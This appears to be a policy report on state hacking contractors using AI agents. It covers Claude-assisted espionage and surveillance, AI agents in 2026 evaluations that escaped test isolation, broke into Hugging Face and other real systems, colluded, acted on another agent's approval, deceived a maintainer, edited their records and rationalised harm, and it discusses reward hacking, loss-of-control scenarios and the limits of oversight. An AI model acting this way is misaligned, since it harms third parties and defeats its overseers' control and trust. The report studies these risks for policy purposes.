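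The hackers kept a few decisions for themselves. They chose the targets, approved the step from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, authorised the use of stolen passwords to move further into a network, and made the final decision on which data to take. These decisions took them little time. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. In another, Claude went through a database for two to six hours, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on the results.

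Claude's summaries were often wrong, so ten minutes may not have been enough to check them. It frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made things up, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as an important discovery. The hackers had to check its results, which used up some of the time they had saved. If an official oversaw such an operation, their approval would mean little when the agent had invented the finding behind it.

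Anthropic's systems eventually detected the campaign because the activity was sustained. At the campaign's peak, Claude handled thousands of requests at a rate of several per second, faster than any person could type. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them, notified organisations the hackers had attacked and worked with the authorities.

*The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes this as apparently the first public example of AI systems autonomously attacking well-defended targets in several steps. It also says that the AI exploited existing gaps, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, which is somewhat at odds with calling the targets well-defended. The hackers succeeded in only a handful of about 30 attempts, which suggests that they could not get in wherever they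 liked.

### Officials or contractors?

According to Fortune, Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. In its full report, Anthropic does not give the evidence for this or specify whether the operators were government officers or a company working for the government.

The limited evidence fits either contractors or government officers. The hackers seem to have passed their access to other teams once they had collected what they wanted. A contractor that sells access would work this way, but so would an agency with separate units for breaking in and for long-term spying. Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, says the campaign looked like an experiment in how AI could support China's Ministry of State Security. The ministry has its own officers and, according to American prosecutors, many contractors.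 The difference matters legally because an officer's conduct would automatically be attributed to China, while a contractor's usually would not.

### The Mexican agencies

A hacker began using Claude against Mexican government agencies in December 2025. Gambit Security, the Israeli start-up that found the intrusions, said the hacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). In its summary of Gambit's findings, the security company Check Point (2026) says a single operator got into nine agencies by mid-February.

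Gambit has not named a suspect and doesn't think a foreign government was involved, so this was probably not a state operation. It still shows what one person with commercial AI can do to a government.

Some of the supposed victims dispute Gambit's account. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems. Gambit also had a reason to want attention, because it published its research on the day it announced $61 million in funding. But Anthropic and OpenAI both banned accounts that the hacker had used, so Gambit is unlikely to have invented the whole incident. Gambit said ChatGPT had supplied useful advice, while OpenAI said its tools had refused to help.

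The list of victims seems to have grown during the operation. The hacker asked Claude where else government identities might be stored, which Gambit's chief strategy officer took as a sign that some of the break-ins were opportunistic. An agent that answers such questions can widen an operation without disobeying anyone. If a contractor's employee had asked the same question, the official who set the original scope might never have heard about the new targets.

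### The attack on Taiwan

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs said in August 2026 that hackers had used a mix of manual work and AI agents to attack government agencies in July. The ministry said the attacks came from overseas but did not mention China (Blanchard and Satter, 2026, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*, Reuters).

Most of the detail comes from Dream, an Israeli AI company that had published its own findings a day earlier. Dream did not name the country, but the Financial Times identified it as Taiwan. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) cites Dream's figures that up to eight agents worked in parallel for about four days, and that the attackers compromised 85 government accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records. Separate agents rechecked findings before the system accepted them. If this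 worked as Dream describes, the attackers had partly fixed the previous year's problem of false findings.

The accounts differ on how far the attackers got. Lagonsin writes that they broke into a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies, but Blanchard and Satter say only that the agents scanned the nuclear agency for weaknesses.

Nobody has publicly tied the attack to a particular state agency or company. Dream inferred a Chinese connection from the operators' internal messages, which were in simplified Chinese, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). Mainland China uses this script and Taiwan does not, but a great many people write it. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* adds that the order of the targets matches known Chinese intelligence priorities, but warns that the attribution rests on Dream alone. Dream,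 which works with governments, declined to share its data with Reuters. One of its founders, Shalev Hulio, also co-founded NSO Group. However, the ministry independently confirmed that AI agents had taken part.

Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep told Reuters that people should not exaggerate what the agents did. "There's still a human in there somewhere," he said, because somebody had to choose the target and set the objective.

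### Contractors who used Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows the role of contractors more clearly. It covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of the contractors used Claude for surveillance rather than hacking. The company chose its most notable cases, so they are weak evidence of how common such work is.

| Operation | Who probably ran it | What Claude did |
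|---|---|---|
| Phone surveillance in Mali | An independent consultant working with the state intelligence service | Most of the engineering |
| Recruiting informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria | A contractor for Chinese state security (low confidence) | Profiles of possible recruits, messages in Arabic, live translation |
| Briefings on Chinese dissidents and foreign news | A contractor with Chinese government clients (medium confidence) | Daily reports, with little human involvement |
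| Espionage and research on software flaws from Changsha, China | A Chinese-speaking group that included two students | Reconnaissance, flaw research and bulk collection of documents |
| Espionage against Ukraine and European governments | A group linked to the Russian state | Much of the operation, with a person choosing each target |

The Changsha group most resembles the hacking firms of the i-Soon era. It targeted about 50 organisations, including foreign government agencies, and some of its systems kept collecting documents and looking for flaws while their owners were away. One of the students had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive job at Qi Anxin, i-Soon's larger partner and competitor. The documents the group collected matched the interests of Chinese intelligence, but Anthropic names no customer, and the group also attacked Chinese companies,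 which a state client would not obviously want. The group may have been working for an agency, hoping to sell to one, or building a portfolio.

In the Russian case, AI agents rewrote the group's tools when security products began to detect them. Judge Hamilton inferred NSO's intent from this kind of decision. The Russian group had largely automated it, although its members had built the system to make such decisions.

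People still made the choices they cared about most, such as whom to target and what to do with the results. Anthropic also notes that more autonomy does not necessarily mean more harm, and that people directed every step of several of the most serious intrusions it found.

### What Twenty has sold

Twenty, a start-up in Arlington, Virginia, openly sells the US government AI software for offensive operations. Its name refers to the Double-Cross System, a British counter-espionage operation in the Second World War.

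The most reliable facts about the company come from contract records. *The Pentagon is spending millions of dollars on AI Hackers* (Griffin, 2026) cites federal records of a contract with US Cyber Command worth up to $12.6 million and a $240,000 research contract with the Navy. Bloomberg Law's *US Military Hackers Go on Offense With Help From Cyber Startup* (2025) gives the same maximum for the Cyber Command contract and dates it to the summer of 2025. The government may have spent much less than that maximum.

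In June 2026 Twenty raised $100 million at a valuation of $1 billion, bringing its total funding to $138 million, according to Axios' *Cyber warfare startup Twenty is now worth $1 billion*. Its chief executive, Joseph Lin, said, "We were founded to industrialize cyber warfare." He said the company had contracts with the military and the intelligence community but would not describe them. The contracts on public record total less than a tenth of the money Twenty has raised, so its investors are either betting on future sales or know about work that the public does not.

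In its launch announcement, carried in Pulse 2.0's *Twenty*, Twenty promised "agentic" systems that would automate an entire offensive operation. The contract records do not confirm this marketing claim, and The Next Web's *A startup that builds offensive cyber weapons just became a $1bn unicorn* calls the product descriptions deliberately vague. Bloomberg Law reports, more modestly, that Twenty wants to help military hackers automate their work. If so, the company would only build the software and government staff would run it, which should be easier to supervise. But NSO described Pegasus in much the same way, even though that software left its operators very little to do.

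It is also unclear whose AI the company uses. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted in June that Twenty had not disclosed this and had raised far too little money to train a leading general-purpose model. According to a headline reposted on Startup Kit's *The Pentagon Is Using This $1.2 Billion Startup’s AI To Automate Cyberwarfare*, the company uses models from Anthropic and OpenAI. That is weak evidence, but a small firm would almost certainly have to build on somebody else's model, whether rented or downloaded.

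### Cyber Command and the NSA

Cyber Command got its first dedicated budget for AI programmes in 2026, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). The article does not give the amount. The command is using the money to pilot commercial AI and to build systems that let its operators switch between models, including to an open Chinese one.

Brigadier General Reid Novotny, the command's chief AI officer, told Axios that it was testing different degrees of human oversight but would "never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool". He said existing military rules already protected hospitals and schools, and that the command would check that a model behaved as described. This is a statement of policy by the official responsible for introducing the technology, and it doesn't specify how many decisions a person would make. The hackers in Anthropic's 2025 case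 also kept a human in the loop.

The National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly uses Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release because of its hacking abilities. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*, notes that the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the arrangement, and that the engineers may only have been adapting the model. Small Wars Journal's *NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026) describes the use of Mythos in offensive missions as unconfirmed. The evidence that the engineers were there is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular operation.

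If the report is right, Anthropic is a contractor as well as a model developer. The company that caught a Chinese group using Claude would then be helping an American agency with similar work, and it would be unlikely to publish a threat report about its own customer. But Anthropic has not done everything the government wanted. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* explains that the company was in a legal fight with the Pentagon at the time, partly because it had tried to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance.

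Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, that could lead to the use of their models on classified systems. It also says that the August 2026 presidential memorandum on private-sector cyber operations does not exclude AI agents.

### How capable the agents are

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months. These are largely software tasks with answers that an examiner can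 check. In a live network, defenders can respond and a mistake can expose the whole operation, so the figure does not measure how long a model could hack unattended.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. The best of these trail the leading closed models by some months, which is a real handicap when progress is this fast. But a model some months behind the leaders of late 2026 is probably still stronger than the one the hackers used in September 2025. Attackers also have not needed the best models. Every hacking and surveillance case in Anthropic's 2026 report involved its ordinary models, not Mythos or the similarly advanced Fable.

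### Fewer employees, fewer witnesses

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says a single government employee or contractor can now automate work that used to require teams of analysts, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). A Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups has shrunk from many teams to a single office that uses AI to produce thousands of investigations a month.

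A contractor that replaces staff with AI agents saves money but loses people who might have objected or talked. At i-Soon, an unhappy employee probably leaked the files, and the boss learned of the mistaken attack on a university from an employee. An agent working alone might have made the same mistake without anyone noticing.

Mali is the clearest example. One consultant used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. Malian law requires a court order to disclose certain records, but the part of the system that writes a dossier on any phone number no longer requires a warrant. A project of this size would once have needed a team of engineers, several of whom would have known that the warrant requirement had been removed. They might have kept quiet, since opposing the security services in Mali is dangerous, but any of them could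 have refused or warned someone outside.

An AI model can refuse too, as Claude did with some requests in the Mexican case and several in the operation against Uyghurs. It also refused to help with a weekly Chinese report on suppressing unrest. The user tried again and got guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", the authorities' term for measures that can include coercive questioning. An employee who refuses an order remembers it and may tell someone, whereas only the user knows that a model refused unless someone else reads the log.

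Having fewer employees also helps the state, because fewer people can steal secrets. It would not have helped much at Trenchant, where the thief was the general manager, one of the last people the firm would have replaced with software.

AI agents tend to leave detailed records. In the 2025 campaign, Claude documented each stage as it went. Gambit found the Mexican hacker's conversations with Claude in publicly accessible material, and Dream recovered 1,395 files from the attack on Taiwan. A careless contractor could therefore expose an unusually complete account of an operation even if no employee leaked it.

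### More targets and fewer outside observers

Agents make each break-in attempt cheaper, and Anthropic expects this to make it worthwhile to attack targets that hackers would once have ignored. Speculative hacking of the kind i-Soon allegedly did would become more attractive, while the state would still face the diplomatic consequences whenever a victim found out. Supervisors also have less time to consider each approval, because they have more intrusions to oversee in the same working day.

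The developer of a hosted model is an imperfect check on a contractor. Anthropic admits that in one of its Chinese surveillance cases, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened. But the developer is often the only outsider who can see any of the work, and a contractor can avoid that oversight by running an open-weight model on its own machines. Klein told Axios that Anthropic had seen users switch to open models once its enforcement became too much trouble. The Malian platform already ran on local models, so banning the consultant's account stopped further engineering help but did not affect the surveillance.

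AI also makes it harder to work out who was behind an attack. Anthropic writes that sophistication is no longer a reliable clue, because a lone activist can now run a campaign that once required a team. Uren describes SilkParasite, a group that the security company Bitdefender links to China with medium confidence. The group appears to have used AI to help write several families of malware, which makes it harder for investigators to connect its operations. Both developments help states that want deniability, because their contractors are harder to distinguish from other attackers and harder to track from one attack to the next.

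### Has a contractor lost control of an agent?

None of these cases shows a state contractor losing control of an AI agent. The hackers in the 2025 campaign received false findings but still decided when to go further. The Changsha group left its systems running unattended, but there is no sign that it was unable to stop them. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into other companies' systems, as Just Security describes, but OpenAI was running an evaluation, not a government operation.

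A real failure could easily stay secret, since neither the contractor nor the agency would want to disclose it. The victim might find an intruder but would have no way of knowing that it had entered the system by mistake.

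## Agents that went beyond their instructions, and the risk of losing control (2026)

Hacking software spread past its intended targets long before AI agents existed, and the two best-known cases came from governments' own services. In 2026, AI agents exceeded their instructions in tests run by two American developers and a British government institute. None of the tests involved a contractor hacking for a state, but they are the best public evidence of how this happens and how long people take to notice.

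### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's centrifuges, turned up in 2010 on computers in several other countries. Its makers had programmed it to sabotage only equipment set up like that in the Iranian plant, so most owners of other infected machines just had to remove it. The spread still hurt the operation because it let security researchers find and analyze the malware. Most of these researchers attribute it to American and Israeli intelligence agencies, though neither government has admitted responsibility.

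NotPetya, a destructive worm, did far more damage. It started in Ukraine in June 2017 and within hours had disabled companies around the world, including some in Russia. A White House assessment put the cost at more than $10 billion. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) puts the combined cost of NotPetya and WannaCry, another 2017 worm, at more than $14 billion. The United States and Britain blamed Russia's military, and American prosecutors later charged six of its intelligence officers. It is unclear whether the officers misjudged how far the worm would spread or did not care. On the scale that Stix and colleagues use for AI, NotPetya's cost alone would be several times the threshold for a bounded loss of control.

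Government officers seem to have run both operations, so a ban on contractors would not have prevented either. Both programs also spread by fixed rules, which an analyst could in principle have studied beforehand to see where they might go, whereas an AI agent can find a route that nobody programmed.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer to prove it succeeded. The agents ran on isolated virtual machines without direct internet access, and OpenAI meant them to work separately, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack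 mainly to an unreleased research model.

Many tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they had read about the test online and believed the grader would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version did not, so the attack did not improve their scores.

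Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, through its AI-assisted monitoring. On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI system had entered part of its production infrastructure, but the company did not yet know whose system it was. OpenAI's alarm went off on July 19, eight days after its agents first got into Hugging Face's servers, and was triggered by their activity inside OpenAI's own network. OpenAI connected that activity to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day and disclosed the connection on July 21.

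In late May, about seven weeks before OpenAI understood the problem, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed a shared service. Security staff repaired it and the tests resumed, but the people leading that response did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

The known harm was modest for an intrusion of this kind. The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) said in a July update that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. The company's customer data was not affected.

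One agent was preparing to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, noting that its task did not cover them. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. No person had approved anything, which is particularly worrying for anyone who relies on approvals. Other agents read the same messages and refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

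OpenAI published a 37-page report and let two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the models' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. That period leaves out the signs in May and most of the attack on OpenAI's own network. In a September letter to the company, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time that "related incidents have been happening for a while", and asked for a list of all of them by September 24.

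### Three break-ins that Anthropic found afterwards

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start checking its own hacking tests on July 23. By the next day, Anthropic had found that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations, first in April. The incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

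In each case, Claude's task was to find a secret on a fictional network. An outside company, Irregular, provided the test environment. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but Claude was online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompt did not limit where Claude could look.

Three different models were involved:

- Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of real data. In all four of its runs it recognised that the systems were real, and it kept going.
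- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library, where 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. Its reasoning noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then concluded that the environment must be staged, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

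The two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach by July 30 had not noticed anything.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developer wants. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also named two alignment problems. The models explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. The later account is more convincing, because a wrong prompt cannot fully explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that the systems were real.

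Of the four cases, this one is also the most like a government contract, with Anthropic as the customer and Irregular as the supplier. Both were wrong about which systems the agent could reach. The mistake lasted about three months, even though neither company had a reason to deceive the other.

### Three days at the UK AI Security Institute

In late July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models to compare two simulated networks. AISI had isolated the test machines from its other systems but left them online so that the agents could download tools. It did not instruct the agents to stay off the open internet or avoid deceiving people.

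AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless, so records that an agent can change are poor evidence of what it did.

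The behaviour began on July 25. On July 28 AISI's security team received an alert about data leaving through an anonymity network, and it ended every run within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, and AISI had no system designed to watch the tests as they ran. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it says that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended more on attentive people than on any technical barrier.

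AISI also found that some of its prompts had wrongly led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. This does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went beyond what was permitted in runs where they had the instructions they needed. OpenAI says AISI told it on August 3 about its model's part in the incident. AISI published its own account the next day.

### The government websites

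On September 25 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. They had read public information from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no sign that the agents had used SEC credentials, or had seen non-public information or changed anything at the SEC. The word "infiltrated" in the title of Moon's *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* (2026) is stronger than that finding supports, at least for the SEC.

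The Education Department's case looks more serious. *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes an attempted intrusion. Transluce, an AI research company, said the agents tried and failed to get data from the department's civil rights office. The Russian state newspaper Российская газета reported this in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI пытались взломать сайты госведомств США* (2026), relaying The New York Times.

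OpenAI's chief executive described an "extensive and ongoing review" of how its agents had used the internet in training and testing, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026). The disclosure came one day after Blumenthal's deadline, which may be a coincidence, and more than two months after OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack. Even a company that was looking hard for such incidents therefore took a long time to report them all.

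### How artificial the tests were

The incidents in the July tests are weak evidence about how ordinary customers' agents behave. The testers had switched off safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks, to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI later found that running the models with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Some tasks had no known solution, and testers repeat such tasks thousands of times, so rare behaviour has many chances to appear. AISI says there is no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

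In some respects, however, the test conditions are closer to those of a state's hacking contractor than to an office worker's. A contractor would want a model that does not refuse to hack, and would have to connect it to the internet. The agent would be unable to find a way into some targets, and nobody could tell it this in advance.

The contractor would have one advantage, since it could give its agent an accurate description of the situation and a list of permitted targets. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed offline if the prompt had explained what was in scope. But one of OpenAI's agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside its task and attacked it anyway. Clear instructions would probably make such behaviour rarer but not rule it out.

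### Would a secretive contractor have noticed?

The following table shows the same four incidents as if they had happened at a company that hacks for a government and wants to keep the work secret. The answers are judgements, not findings.

| Incident | Would it have noticed? | Would it have stopped the agents? | Would it have disclosed this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Probably, once the agents attacked the company's own network | Yes, to protect itself | Probably not |
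| Anthropic's tests | Probably not | Only in the run where the model stopped by itself | No |
| AISI's tests | Less likely than AISI, because a hacking company often disguises its traffic | Yes, if it noticed | No |
| Government websites | Probably not, since most of the activity looked like ordinary research | Probably not | No |

AISI caught its agent because a research institute rarely sends data through an anonymity network. A company that hides its traffic every day would not have noticed anything odd. Most other signs that an agent has exceeded its instructions, such as scanning strangers' computers or collecting passwords, can likewise be part of its normal work, so somebody has to compare each action with the list of authorised targets to tell the difference.

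Disclosure also helped other organisations find their own problems. Anthropic reviewed its old tests because OpenAI had published an admission two days earlier. If contractors kept their failures secret, each would have to learn from its own. A contractor whose agent had broken into Hugging Face would probably have read the public announcement of July 16, realised that Hugging Face could not identify the attacker, and kept quiet.

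A contractor would plausibly watch its agent more closely than a laboratory would. A conspicuous agent can ruin a secret operation and lose the contractor its next contract, while a researcher with 141,006 test runs has little reason to read any particular one. The hackers in Anthropic's 2025 case did approve each major step. But the same commercial interest also gives a contractor a reason to hide what it sees from the official who is paying.

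### How many people would it take to check?

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a contractor's agents work on 100 targets at once and take 200 consequential actions a day against each, such as entering a new system or copying a set of files. That makes 20,000 decisions a day to review. A reviewer who spends one minute on each and works for eight hours without a break gets through 480, so the contractor would need 42 reviewers. For comparison, i-Soon had around 100 employees in total.

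One minute per decision is short, given that the hackers in the 2025 campaign took up to ten minutes to approve a break-in. At five minutes per decision, the contractor would need 209 reviewers. Agents also work at night, so without night reviewers, an action proposed in the evening has to wait until morning or go ahead unchecked.

Reading only a sample takes much less work but tends to miss rare failures. An auditor who read a random 1 percent of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched would have had about a 6 percent chance of picking any of the six bad ones. Before July, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its test records.

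The contractor could instead ask people to approve only the most important steps. With four approvals per target each day, at five minutes each, five reviewers would be enough. The other 19,600 actions would go ahead without approval, so safety would depend on having picked the right 400. If the agent picks them, it has to recognise a serious action before taking it. Mythos 5 briefly recognised that publishing its malicious software was serious, but then reasoned its way out of that conclusion and published it.

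### How an operator could lose an agent

An operator can lose control of a hacking agent in several ways, and the 2026 tests provide at least partial examples of some of them.

The first danger is misalignment, in which an agent may pursue a goal other than its operator's, as OpenAI's agents did when they sought answers they did not need. Training can make this worse. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems. Anthropic's ordinary models did not misbehave to the same degree.

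Even a large developer finds it hard to keep models from learning to cheat during training. In the spring Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. A contractor that trained an open-weight model to hack better would reward it for breaking into systems, and would probably have far fewer people to check what else it was learning.

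An adversary could also capture the agent, which might then attack the state that paid for it. The adversary might break into the channel that carries the operator's commands, or plant instructions in files it expects the agent to read. The OpenAI agent that accepted a "GO" from a stranger shows how little effort this could take.

Agents can cause problems together even if each one works as designed. OpenAI's agents interfered with one another, and some ignored requests to pause. Similarly, two government bureaus with separate contracts, like i-Soon's customers, could easily send agents into the same network without knowing it. Each agent might mistake the other for a defender and respond by spreading further or deleting its traces.

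The most dangerous consequence would be escalation between states. Dubber and Lazar expect governments to use military agents against electricity, fuel and water supplies, because threatening to cut off these services gives them leverage. They also think smaller states may want an automatic "cyber dead hand" that would retaliate if an attack killed their leaders or cut them off. They argue that competition will push states to use such agents before testing them properly.

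An agent might also stray into a computer connected with nuclear command. The other side would have very little time to decide whether this was the start of an attack. The responsible government could calm the situation most quickly by calling to explain, but it would have to admit that the agent was its own. A state that had used a contractor to keep the operation deniable might hesitate, and it might also need to ask the contractor what the agent was doing.

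### Is 2028 to 2030 still a good estimate?

At the start of 2026, a simple extrapolation suggested that an AI agent might be able to run a month-long hacking campaign without help sometime between 2028 and 2030. It used METR's measure of task length and counted a month of work as about 192 hours. The best public model in December 2025 could handle software tasks of about six and a half hours, and that length was doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, it would reach 192 hours in late 2028, after nearly five more doublings. AISI had measured a shorter length for hacking tasks, an hour and 20 minutes in mid-2025, doubling about every eight months, which would move the date to spring 2030.

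Progress has since been faster. METR's figures for November 2026 are 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, the remaining doublings, fewer than three, would take about ten months, which moves the software estimate from late 2028 to around September 2027. If hacking skills have also been doubling every 3.6 months since mid-2025, which is only an assumption, the hacking estimate moves to about the same time.

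METR's figures are for tasks that a model completes only half the time, which is too unreliable for espionage. At an 80 percent success rate, the December 2025 model's task length falls from six and a half hours to 55 minutes. A long campaign also requires skills that software tests measure poorly, such as staying hidden and keeping servers running. But attackers can often retry with little effort, and OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in real systems in July 2026. The 2028 to 2030 range now looks about a year too late for the basic ability, but reliable secrecy could take longer.

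### Why failures may stay bounded

People will probably contain most failures, even very damaging ones. The 2026 agents were trying to finish a test, not to keep themselves running afterward. Anthropic found no case of Claude copying itself out of its environment. OpenAI's agents ran on the company's own computers, so it could shut them down once it understood what was happening. An agent that relies on a model hosted by a developer stops working when the developer closes the account. To escape permanently, an agent would have to find its own computers, keep them running and resist everyone trying to remove it.

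Dubber and Lazar disagree, arguing that a military agent could spread copies or pieces of itself across many networks and repair the gaps when defenders removed some, so defenders could never be sure they had found every piece. The two sides disagree mainly about this ability, because without it a runaway agent is a serious but temporary problem.

Sceptics object that AI agents are fragile and easily confused by unfamiliar or deceptive input. Dubber and Lazar reply that networks are easier to understand than battlefields, because traffic follows well-specified rules. They point out that WannaCry and NotPetya did enormous damage without being able to adapt.

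The comparison with the worms supports the sceptics in one respect, because each worm was only a few hundred kilobytes, while a leading AI model can be roughly a million times larger and needs expensive chips. Dubber and Lazar answer that thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes out of large companies without anyone noticing in time, and that an agent could install its full model only on machines with enough room. But moving that much data unnoticed is easier than running a model of that size unnoticed for months. Dubber and Lazar concede that a model spread over distant machines would be slow and hard to coordinate, though they expect engineers to solve this within a few years.

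A ban on such weapons might make the argument unnecessary, but Dubber and Lazar doubt that one would work. Offensive software is cheap and deniable, and a state cannot show inspectors its exploits without making them useless.

Permanent loss of control therefore seems unlikely for the agents of 2026. A bounded failure could still be as expensive as NotPetya, and most of the cost would depend on how soon somebody noticed and was willing to report it. Dubber and Lazar also warn governments not to give these agents to proxies, who may lack the discipline and technical supervision to contain them. The 2026 incidents are better evidence for that warning than for an agent that nobody can ever remove. Even three organisations with strong safety staff and no reason to hide anything from their supervisors took between three days and about three months to discover what their agents were doing.

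## The United States opens offensive operations to contractors (2025–2026)

While Dubber and Lazar were warning against giving autonomous agents to proxies, the United States was moving towards a bigger role for contractors in hacking generally. In August 2026 President Trump ordered a programme that lets private companies break into and destroy foreign criminals' systems under federal supervision.

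### Suppliers, with some exceptions

Before 2026, American companies mainly sold the government the means to hack. Nick Leiserson, a panellist in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), said companies provided the equipment and US forces used it. But Cybersecurity Dive reports that a few defence contractors already helped with hacking operations. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, says firms had long held contracts to provide access and even "effects", the military term for disrupting, damaging or manipulating a target. It adds that they did so within their own infrastructure, which may mean little more than closing criminals' accounts on a company's own servers.

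Companies acting for themselves had less freedom. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law that NSO broke, makes no exception for a victim who "hacks back" at a thief. Microsoft has a unit that dismantles criminal networks by legal means, and Google recently set up a similar one. Some people in Washington wanted to let companies do more, and debated reviving letters of marque, the licences that once let private shipowners capture enemy vessels.

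In October 2025 Dartmouth College brought together thirty experts from government, industry, universities and venture capital. DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus wrote afterwards in *From Chaos to Capability* that the government wanted private help in cyberspace but had no coherent public framework for it. Insurance Journal reported in *Trump Administration Turning to Private Firms in Cyber Offensive* (2025) that by December the administration was drafting a strategy that would enlist companies, and that private firms had no legal basis for offensive operations of their own.

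### The March strategy and the denials

The White House released *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* on March 6, 2026. The strategy promised to "unleash the private sector" by creating incentives to find and disrupt adversaries' networks, but it did not explain what companies would be allowed to do.

Officials soon played this down. The Record's *White House pours cold water on cyber ‘letters of marque’ speculation* quotes Thomas Lind, a senior adviser on cyber policy, telling a conference in Prague, "We're not interested in fighting pirates with pirates." On the same day, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in Washington that he wanted companies to share what they could see of hostile networks and was not talking about them engaging in offensive campaigns. The law firm WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations*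 (2026) concluded that the rules on hacking back had not changed.

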